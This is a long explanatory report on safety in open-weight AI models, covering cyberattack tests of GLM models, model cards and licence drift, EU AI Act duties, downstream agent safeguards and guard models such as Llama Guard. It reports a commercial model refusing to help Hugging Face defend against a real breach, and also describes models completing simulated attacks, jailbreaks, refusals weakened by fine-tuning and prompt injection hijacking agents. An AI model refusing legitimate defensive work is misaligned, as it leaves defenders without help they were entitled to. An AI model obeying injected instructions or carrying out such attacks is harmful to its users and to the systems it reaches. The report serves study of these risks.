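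By then, GLM-5.3 was more dangerous to misuse than GLM-5.2. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 60 points on a broader index of nine tests, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5.

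Two weeks of early access could also let security partners use the model to find and repair security flaws before attackers have it. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 such flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. However, two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software.

### Whether open models help defenders

Clem Delangue has a practical reason to value a model that refuses less. He is the chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. In July 2026, the company was dealing with a security breach that involved OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

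Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers can adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, which locks up an organisation's files and demands payment, can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

The breach supports Delangue on one point, because a safeguard that could not distinguish a defender from an attacker hindered a real defence. But Hugging Face employs people who can run a large model on short notice and interpret what it finds. Most hospitals don't, so its success is weak evidence that they could do the same. Attackers also use open tools. Axios mentions research by the company Dream, which found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

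Delangue and Papadatos could agree on every test result and still disagree about release, because their dispute depends on how many defenders can use such a model before attackers do, and none of these tests measure that. A middle course is to release a model only to trusted defenders. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, and the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This kept the model from most attackers, but a company outside the programme could not have used it to respond to a breach.

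Their disagreement also affects how to interpret a refusal rate. A developer that shares Delangue's view might want its model to help with exploit development and count refusals of such requests as faults. Z.ai says it designed GLM-5.3's protections to allow legitimate uses such as fixing bugs and authorised security testing. GLM-5.2 may therefore have built attacks on known flaws partly because Z.ai intended it to.

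### Missing methods or a decision not to use them

The same high harmful-answer rate can have different causes. The developer may never have learned the safety methods its rivals use, may have known them and decided against them, or may have applied them and then weakened their effect with later training.

FAR.AI favours the second explanation for the models it broke. It says every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use, and concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". This is plausible for Google, which trained Gemma 3 to refuse well enough to come near the top of the Huawei ranking. A lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro broke so easily. But FAR.AI also says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. A small company may know about the same defences but lack the staff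 and money to build them.

GPT-OSS is weak evidence about the spread of safety methods for a different reason. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment and has trained models to refuse for years, so its open models show that strong refusals are possible in models with public weights, but not that its methods reached other developers. The improvement in Qwen, GLM and Mistral models is more relevant because their developers may have learned from published work, though they may also have devised their own methods or put more effort into old ones. Li and colleagues interpret the differences between model families as signs that developers differ in how much they invest in safety research and how mature their training is, but their tests don't measure either of these.

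The evidence suggests that Z.ai knew at least something about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Z.ai must have either trained it to refuse or built on data that taught it to. The reasons for the gaps in its safeguards are unclear, because Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. Comparing the model just before and just after its safety training would help explain the gaps, as would testing the same weights with and without Z.ai's own screening.

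Chinese regulation may also affect which restrictions developers choose. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, notes in The Next Web that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A company that has trained its model to avoid political subjects knows how to train refusals, but it may lack the biologists needed to decide which biology questions the model should refuse.

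## Model cards and licences as models are copied and modified

Independent tests of a model help a downstream developer only if that developer knows about them. Hugging Face can show a model's card and licence on the same page as its weights, so developers can look there for what the original developer tested and which uses it forbids. Both documents are also easy to copy, so if ease of copying were enough to make safety information spread, copied and modified models should come with it.

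Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Their proposed card, which *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces in outline, has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use section also covers uses the developer considers out of scope. The card has no section for how well a model's safeguards resist attack, though a developer can add one.

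A licence sets out what other people may do with the model. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with each copy. Other licences, including those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, restrict how people may use the model.

### One base model and its descendants

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models across five generations. Granite's 18 children are 13 quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants.

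The study shows how the models in this family are related but not what their cards contain, so this example of what could go wrong is hypothetical. Suppose IBM's card reported how often Granite answers harmful requests. Someone publishing a quantised copy might replace the card with installation instructions. If they instead copied the card word for word, its test results would still describe the original model, and perhaps nobody would have repeated the tests on the copy.

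Fine-tuning creates a more serious problem because it can weaken refusals, as Budathoki and colleagues found. Even a faithful copy of IBM's card might then give a harmful-answer rate that is far too low, and the fine-tuner would have to run the test again. The card for a later descendant might name only that model's immediate parent. A reader looking for IBM's original warnings would then have to work back through several cards, any of which might not name the model before it.

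### How cards change from parent to child

To see how often information changes in this way, Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models. They gathered each model's metadata (the tags that record its licence, languages, task and parent) and the text of every available card. They linked children to parents through the tags, so the study misses any relationship that nobody recorded.

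Researchers compared models by how often each term appeared in their metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If each fine-tune had changed at random, it would have stayed closer to its parent than to the other fine-tune, so fine-tunes must tend to change in similar ways. Shared training software that fills in the same fields could be one cause.

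For a single trait, such as language or licence, they measured the change between parent and child as

$$\text{change}=\frac{\text{number of values that only one of the two models lists}}{\text{number of values that at least one of them lists}}$$

If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, they share one language out of three, and the change is 2/3. Each model has only one licence in this data, so the change is 0 if parent and child have the same licence and 1 otherwise.

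About 67% of all models had a card. The median card had 2,073 characters, or about 238 words. Models with recorded relatives almost always had a card, but a child model's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the text.

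This comparison may exaggerate the decline. A parent model with a thousand children is counted a thousand times in the average, so the figure for parents largely reflects the cards of a few famous models. Companies write those cards for a launch, while a child model may be a volunteer's weekend experiment. The figures also imply that the average child's card had about 5,000 characters, more than the average of 3,576 for all cards on the site.

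### What the cards leave out

A model card's length is a poor guide to its safety content. A shorter card may have lost a table of coding scores but kept every warning, or it may link to the parent model's card, which contains the warnings. A long card may consist mostly of installation instructions. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models have in common, measured 31 features, including card length, but none directly recorded whether a card had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Its researchers found explicit sections on at least one of these topics in 12 of the 18 popular cards they read.

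Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used keywords to identify the sections in 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, using data from October 2022. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the sections on uses, 8.1% discussed misapplications, such as malicious use or use in high-stakes situations.

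Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, provide a newer count. They ran a tool that turns information about a model into a machine-readable inventory, and applied it to 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found descriptions of technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%.

| Source | Group | Share that documents limitations |
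|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 data | All 32,111 cards | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 data | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models | 39.0% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | All 97,940 models | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | Models that list both a research paper and a dataset | 49.0% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | Models that list neither | 7.2% |

The overall shares are almost the same in 2022 and 2026, but the two studies counted different things in different groups of models, so documentation may still have improved. The newer tool also misses information. It found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is implausible because well-known cards such as Stable Diffusion's have a section on intended use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of 100 selected cards covered out-of-scope uses, so results depend heavily on which cards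 researchers choose and how they count.

The differences within each study are more informative. Liang and colleagues found that the top 100 cards described limitations more than twice as often as cards overall. Erfan and colleagues found that models listing a paper and a dataset described limitations about seven times as often as models listing neither. Researchers are used to writing about the limits of their work, which fits the idea that safety documents depend on expertise. Large laboratories also have more staff to write these documents.

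In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending only about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared the three weeks before and after, and found that weekly downloads of these models rose moderately relative to those of 92 similar models. A developer may therefore gain something from a good card, contrary to the simplest version of the private-cost argument. But the new cards described the models as a whole, so users may have valued the instructions more than the warnings. Running a thorough safety evaluation also takes longer than the 40 minutes in which a developer could write one up.

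Demand for safety information may also be low. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, documentation and tutorials in 72, and bias and content moderation in only four. This is weak evidence, because people mostly use these forums to get a model working, and a company with a question about safety might ask the developer privately.

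Software can add information to model cards as well as make them more uniform. Liang and colleagues found that only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and that model-building tools had apparently written about 85% of those sections automatically. A similar tool could copy a parent model's safety section into a child model's card and mark the test results as the parent's. This would preserve the warnings without requiring expertise from the uploader, but it would not show whether the child model was still safe.

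### Licences that lose their restrictions

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them. Many of the parents had permissive licences, so the 85% of pairs with matching licences doesn't show how often child models keep a restrictive one.

Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the licence changes they saw, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. If developers had switched licences at random, no order would have fitted much more than half of the changes. Most of the licences near the start restrict use or commercial activity, like Gemma's and Llama's. Those near the end are permissive or copyleft (copyleft licences require derivatives to remain open on the same terms).

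Some of these changes conflict with the parent's terms. Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which forbids uses such as generating pornography. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how the model is used. The new label doesn't cancel Google's rights, and no licence can physically prevent misuse, but a law-abiding company that downloads the derivative may never learn that the restrictions exist.

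Restrictions are even less likely to reach the finished application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licences from Hugging Face models into software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Licences written specifically for AI models, which often restrict use, were kept in only 4.2% of these cases. For example, of the 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a recognised licence of their own, 314 did not keep the model's type of licence.

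That figure probably overstates the number of violations. An application's licence mainly covers its own code, and a program that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face when it runs may not be redistributing the model. However, Jewitt, Li and colleagues point out in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) that AI licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even when its own code has a different licence. Their software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications, so developers could have avoided most of these conflicts by choosing a different licence.

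Developers also lose documents that have nothing to do with safety. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively licensed models they checked lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models that did supply the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Keeping a notice takes almost no effort and restricts nobody, so unwillingness to accept safety rules can't explain this loss. More likely, developers copy what makes the software run and overlook the rest. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications had the licence text and copyright notice needed for their own code, perhaps because ordinary software has long-established conventions and tools for this.

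### Counting downloads instead of descendants

Counting parent and child models gives a famous model the same weight as an abandoned experiment. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, instead weighted models by downloads, using Hugging Face's records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day to reduce the effect of automated systems.

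The paper seems inconsistent about licences with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses. In a chart caption, it says that open-use licences are declining and that these licences are their main replacement. But in its annual figures, acceptable-use licences fall from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. The caption and the figures could both be right if the increase in acceptable-use licences came before 2023. Since then, the share of downloads with no documented licence has risen from 29.5% to 31.2%, while open-use licences have stayed at around 55%.

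Acceptable-use licences could have kept gaining downloads despite the drift Laufer and colleagues found. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restricted base model has a million downloads and 100 children with 200 downloads each. If 80 of the children switch to a permissive licence, 80% of the derivations have lost the restrictions. Yet more than 98% of the family's downloads are still of models under the restricted licence, because nearly everyone downloads the original.

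The download figures are better for estimating how many people see a restriction when they obtain a model, and the family trees are better for estimating whether the restriction survives modification. Neither shows whether anyone obeys it. In the download data, three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If they kept the original cards and licences with every copy, the documents would reach many developers who never visit the original model's page.

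### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to give companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to have a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations.

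The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a model's provider must give downstream companies, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, licence, size, technical requirements and information about its training and testing data. It does not explicitly require the results of safety tests, known ways around the safeguards or recommended guard models, though a downstream company could argue that it needs these to understand the model's limitations. Providers must record evaluation results in separate technical documentation and show it to the EU's AI Office on request, so the regulator may see test results that the model's customers do not.

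Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations poses such a risk. According to the news site PPC Land, a developer also loses the exemption by charging for commercial use or, in most cases, by collecting personal data in return for access.

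The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models already provide. This argument works better for technical details than for safety, because the published files show a model's architecture but not whether anyone has tested its safeguards.

Most developers who modify a model have no duties as model providers. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data.

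| Developer | Documents it must give downstream companies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a closed general-purpose model | Full set |
| Provider of an open-source model without systemic risk | None, if it meets the conditions |
| Provider of an open-source model with systemic risk | Full set |
| Modifier that uses more than a third of the original computing power | Information about its changes |
| Modifier that uses less | None as a model provider |

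Fine-tuning and quantisation usually need a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so the threshold probably excludes nearly all of the 146 models derived from Granite. The Commission aims to spare small developers heavy paperwork. But modifications well below the threshold can weaken a model's refusals, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether the original safety information still applies.

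The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Downstream companies can complain about a provider's documentation through their own channel, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Act.

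The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 providers and that some concerned missing summaries of training data. In late November, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

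There is no good evidence yet that the duty to document has changed what developers do. If the Spanish report is right, some providers had not published their training summaries a year after the duty began, but they may do so now that they could face fines. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 or earlier to about 39% in 2025, but their data end in the month the duty began, so they can't show its effect. The 2026 count by Erfan and colleagues came later, but most of the models in it are probably exempt or too small for the rules to cover.

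Public cards may also not show everything providers share, because a provider can send the required documents to its customers privately. A better test would be to ask downstream companies what they received before and after August 2025, and check whether providers covered by the Act improved more than exempt ones.

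## What downstream developers say they do and what their code shows

A developer can download a model, read its model card and still do nothing about safety. Researchers have tried to find out what developers do after downloading a model by asking them, reading their published code and collecting what companies disclose about finished products.

### What developers report

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models trained by others. They contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them, along with five developers from their own network. They discarded two unhelpful interviews, leaving 16. They then turned the interview themes into a questionnaire and collected 86 valid responses through the survey platform Prolific. Nearly half of these respondents had only one or two years' experience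 with deep learning.

The interviewers asked about "AI safety", and the developers mostly took this to mean faults in their own products, such as invented answers, leaked customer data or offensive text. When a developer brought up superintelligence or carbon emissions, the interviewer steered the conversation back. The study therefore covers everyday failures well but reveals little about how developers think about catastrophic misuse.

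To compare these worries with real events, Gao and colleagues categorized 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. One incident can fall into several categories.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable output | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
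| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in the fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |

Survey respondents rated every concern above 4, so the scores barely distinguish one concern from another. Only five of the 16 interviewees brought up malicious use, but 87% of survey respondents called it very or extremely important when the questionnaire named it. The interviewees and survey respondents were different groups of people, but it is also easy to agree that a danger matters when a researcher describes it.

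The interviewees' practices varied more than their concerns. Fourteen of the 16 tested their models for failures, though one team just picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe. Seven filtered what went into or came out of the model, in some cases with simple text-matching rules. The paper mentions a guard model only once, when one developer describes running Meta's Llama Guard on a model's output. Seven monitored their models in use. The developer who used Llama Guard did so by getting a notification for every prompt, which would soon become unmanageable in a popular product. Only five described looking into a model's known weaknesses, for example in research papers or benchmark results.

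In their survey, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned. These included testing but not filtering or monitoring, so the survey cannot show how common those two are. Sixteen per cent of respondents gave testing a low priority when the concern was the model's own behaviour, and 27% did so when the concern was misuse.

Respondents also rated possible obstacles from 1 to 5. A shortage of staff and poor documentation scored highest, at 4.26 each. Poor documentation meant missing or incomplete records of how models and datasets had been checked for risks, which fits the gaps that other researchers found in model cards. Lack of money and time scored 4.00, and the trade-off between safety measures and performance scored lowest, at 3.72. Respondents tended to agree with every obstacle, and the differences between the scores are small, so the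 ranking is only a rough guide.

Half the interviewees said they relied on the companies that supplied their models or data to have already dealt with such failures. One open-source developer, who had 15 years' experience in software but only one in deep learning, said that many people choose Meta and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Another used disclaimers in the documentation to avoid responsibility for failures.

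A larger study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), looked at AI agents that companies already use. The teams it interviewed prioritized quality and correctness over security, and expected system design to provide security, for example by giving an agent read-only access to data. In its survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), the study surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Teams may have set these limits because the agents were unreliable, but the limits also reduce the damage an agent can do.

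According to the same summary, 70% of the agents relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights, so they kept whatever safety training the model came with. Losing refusals through fine-tuning is a problem for the remaining minority, at least among agents of this kind.

### What published code contains

Developers may exaggerate their precautions in an interview, or forget some of them. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, avoided this by inspecting the code of 157 open-source agents on GitHub. They searched for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent". They kept projects that had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) in May 2026, used a language model and could act on the outside world, such as by running commands or editing files. The sample includes OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI,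 so it is not limited to hobby projects.

For each project, reviewers recorded where the agent could act, what restricted its actions, what the tests covered and how an ordinary action might lead to harm. They had to support each label with evidence from the project's files. The totals in the table below differ because some safeguards apply only to certain agents. A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and prompt injection uses hidden instructions to hijack an agent.

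| Test or safeguard | Projects that had it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 of 157 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 of 157 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack-style trials of the agent | 78 of 157 (49.7%) |
| Tests against prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 of 157 (5.1%) |
| Approval or authorisation controls | 137 of the 148 that can run commands (92.6%) |
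| Sandboxing or other isolation | 103 of the 148 that can run commands (69.6%) |
| Limits on websites or browser data | 87 of the 119 exposed to browser risks (73.1%) |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 99 of the 155 where they could leak (63.9%) |

The 92.6% figure from Dai and colleagues includes technical access checks, such as requiring a credential before another program can use the agent, so it does not mean that a person approves each command in nearly all these projects. A project may also protect one route to a command and leave another open. In HexStrike AI, for instance, the reviewers recorded a way to run commands on the host computer without logging in, and found no sandbox.

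The 5.1% figure, on the other hand, probably understates how well the projects are protected against hijacking. Browser Use, an agent that operates websites, has tests that check that forbidden sites stay blocked and that the agent removes password fields from its copy of a page. These restrictions would limit the damage from a hijacking. Dai and colleagues still list Browser Use among the projects without a suitable attack test, because they found no test in which hostile content tries to redirect the agent.

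Code inspection also misses protections that someone else supplies. If an agent sends its requests to Claude, Anthropic's classifiers and account monitoring cover them, but neither appears in the agent's code. If a user then switches the agent to a downloaded model, both protections disappear, although the code stays the same. A company might also put its own filter between its staff and the agent, which outsiders reading the public code would not see.

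The code can also make a project look safer than it is. A user can turn off a sandbox, and Dai and colleagues say they counted whether a safeguard was present, not whether it worked. They used a language model to help find relevant files and checked the results by hand. While developing the categories, they did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight. The gap between 87.3% and 5.1% is too large for occasional disagreements to explain.

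The study has no separate category for guard models, so it cannot show how many projects screen for harmful requests. The safeguards it counts mostly protect the files, passwords and computer of the person running the agent. Their frequency fits the explanation that developers adopt safeguards against harms they would bear themselves. But a hijacked agent also harms its own user, and very few projects test for hijacking. Self-interest can't explain the lack of testing unless developers underestimate the danger or don't know how to test for it.

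### What companies disclose about finished agents

Most commercial agents are closed, so outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. All 30 were general-purpose products that could act with little supervision and that either attracted wide public interest or came from a major company. The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, filled in from public sources and correspondence with developers.

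No information was found for 227 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety. That means 56% of the safety fields were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. Developers had published results from internal safety evaluations for only five of the 30 agents (17%), and scores on capability benchmarks for nine.

Four agents had their own system card, a document like a model card that covers a whole product. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. No company that built its agent on another developer's model had published a system card. This matters because a test of the model alone can't show how the agent behaves once it has tools, memory and permission to act.

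A company with an empty field may still have run safety tests and kept the results private, or shown them only to large customers. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

An empty field is weak evidence of how much safety work a developer has done. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Yet Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, so its staff had clearly worked on the problem. Outside security researchers still found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025.

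Companies disclosed more about the security of their customers' data than about AI safety. Only five agents had no documented compliance with a data security standard such as SOC 2, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy software, so sellers have a commercial reason to get one. Agents sold to businesses nevertheless had the most gaps in their safety information, with two thirds of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat agents.

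### Who controls the safeguards

Staufer and colleagues say agents are hard to evaluate partly because companies divide control over them. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets business customers create their own agents in a service called Breeze. OpenAI supplies the models, and HubSpot provides the templates, the tools and the system that runs the agents. The customer decides what an agent does and whether a person must approve its actions. Approval is required by default, but a customer can set an agent to start automatically when data changes and act without approval.

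HubSpot adds a layer of protection from Purple Llama, Meta's collection of openly released safety tools, to a product that uses a third company's model. This is better evidence of use than a download count, but HubSpot has not published results showing how well the protection works in its product. It also commissioned a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but did not publish the findings.

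None of the three parties can check the whole system. The customer cannot inspect OpenAI's model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will invent. OpenAI can test its model before release, but it doesn't choose the databases a customer will connect or the actions an agent may take without approval.

Each party may therefore leave a risk to another. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's game, the upstream developer left safety to the downstream one, while some of the developers Gao interviewed trusted their suppliers to handle it. If both expectations are common, no one will work on some risks. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents also passed responsibility down, generally offering optional safeguards and leaving customers to set them up.

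### Cost, skill or somebody else's job

Developers express much more concern about misuse than their code reflects. Gao's respondents overwhelmingly called malicious use important, but only one in twenty of Dai's projects tested for deliberate attacks. The two studies covered different people, some of their data may have been collected more than a year apart, and many of Gao's respondents presumably built products that can't run commands or browse the web. Still, the comparison suggests that concern alone doesn't lead developers to adopt safety tests.

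Lack of skill best explains this evidence. Most of the agent projects have ordinary tests, so their developers are willing to spend time on testing and know how to do it. But they rarely write tests that require them to think like an attacker and judge a language model's varied responses. Cohen and Levinthal's argument predicts this, since building an agent gives a developer little practice in attacking one. The developers' complaints about staff and documentation also suggest a lack of skill, as does one interviewee's remark that there was no AI safety specialist to consult.

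But skill is hard to separate from cost. A company that lacks a specialist could hire one if it had the money, and attack tests cost more to run than ordinary tests when each attempt needs a response from a paid model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the most thorough safety information in the Agent Index, but they have more money and expertise and face more public scrutiny. Dai and colleagues do not compare projects by the size or expertise of their teams, which might have helped to separate skill from cost.

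There is less evidence that developers see safety as the model maker's job, partly because nobody measured this belief well. Gao and colleagues give no survey figure for reliance on suppliers, and a developer who trusts Meta to handle safety would probably not list that trust as an obstacle. The belief could still explain why only one interviewee mentioned a guard model, since a developer who thinks the model already refuses harmful requests has little reason to add a second filter. The price of Llama Guard can't be the reason, because it is free to download, although running it costs money.

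That belief is more reasonable for a commercial model that comes with its maker's screening than for a downloaded model that comes with none. It is risky for any agent with access to important systems, whichever model it uses. A model maker can train a model to resist hidden instructions in general, but the people who build and configure the agent decide which files, accounts and commands those instructions could reach.

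## Case reports of openly released safety tools

Meta's Llama Guard, the guard model that one of Gao and colleagues' interviewees used, is free to download. At least six other companies have published guard models, and governments and companies have released free software for running safety tests. These tools differ widely in how many developers obtain them, whether anyone uses them and how well they work once in use.

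### From a written policy to a verdict

Making a guard model starts with a written list of harms. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, took 16 categories from a public dataset and added a list of attacks, such as attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes how the company turned these lists into a guard model:

1. Language models wrote examples of each harm and attack. ServiceNow used an open model and some "uncensored" models of its own, and threw out the result whenever a model refused.
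2. Software removed near-duplicates and added typing errors and paraphrases, so that disguised wording would be less likely to fool the guard model.
3. Another language model wrote out the reasoning behind each label.
4. ServiceNow fine-tuned an 8B model on about 328,000 labelled examples, roughly 40% of them unsafe.

An application that uses a guard model puts each conversation into a template and sends it to the guard model. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, a guide for developers, explains that the template for Llama Guard 3 lists 14 hazards defined by the industry group MLCommons. The guard model generates the word "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the hazards it found, such as S1 for violent crimes. The application then has to block the text, pass it or ask a person to review it, because recording the verdict does not block anything.

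Some guard models leave more of the decision to the operator. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle level called "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. Mistral's Shieldstral answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. According to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the operator can turn the answer into a score:

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

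Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. A children's app with a limit of 0.5 would block this text, while a tool for crime novelists with a limit of 0.8 would allow it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges text against a policy the operator writes, not a fixed list of harms. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model reasons about how the policy applies to a text, then ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The operator can change what the model blocks by editing the policy, without retraining it.

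### Llama Guard from 2023 to 2026

Meta released Llama Guard on 7 December 2023 as part of Purple Llama. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) described Meta's aim to "level the playing field" for developers and promised permissive licences. Meta's partners on the project included Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta recommended that developers check all inputs to and outputs from a language model against guidelines suited to their application, and hoped they would customise Llama Guard for these checks.

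Meta based the second and third versions of Llama Guard on newer Llama models, and trained the third to work in eight languages. Llama Guard 4, a 12B model that also screens images, followed on 29 April 2025. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced it alongside two small classifiers that detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, and LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard tools.

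The later versions of Llama Guard are harder to obtain and install than readers of the 2023 announcement might expect. Meta releases Llama Guard 3 under its own licence, and developers must get access approved on Hugging Face before they can download it. Mozilla.ai's toolkit, which gives developers a common way to run different guard models, supports version 3 but deliberately leaves out version 4, because version 4 needs image-processing software that the toolkit does not install, and the toolkit could send it only text anyway.

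Companies that host models have also begun to drop Llama Guard. Groq, which runs open models for paying customers, emailed users on 10 February 2026 and retired Llama Guard 4 in March, recommending the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard instead. Customers who switched had to supply their own policy, whereas Llama Guard came with one.

However, Llama Guard was still available in 2026. Cloudflare's page *llama-guard-3-8b* offered the third version in May, and NVIDIA's page *llama-guard-4-12b* and Meta's documentation page *Hugging Face* listed the fourth in August.

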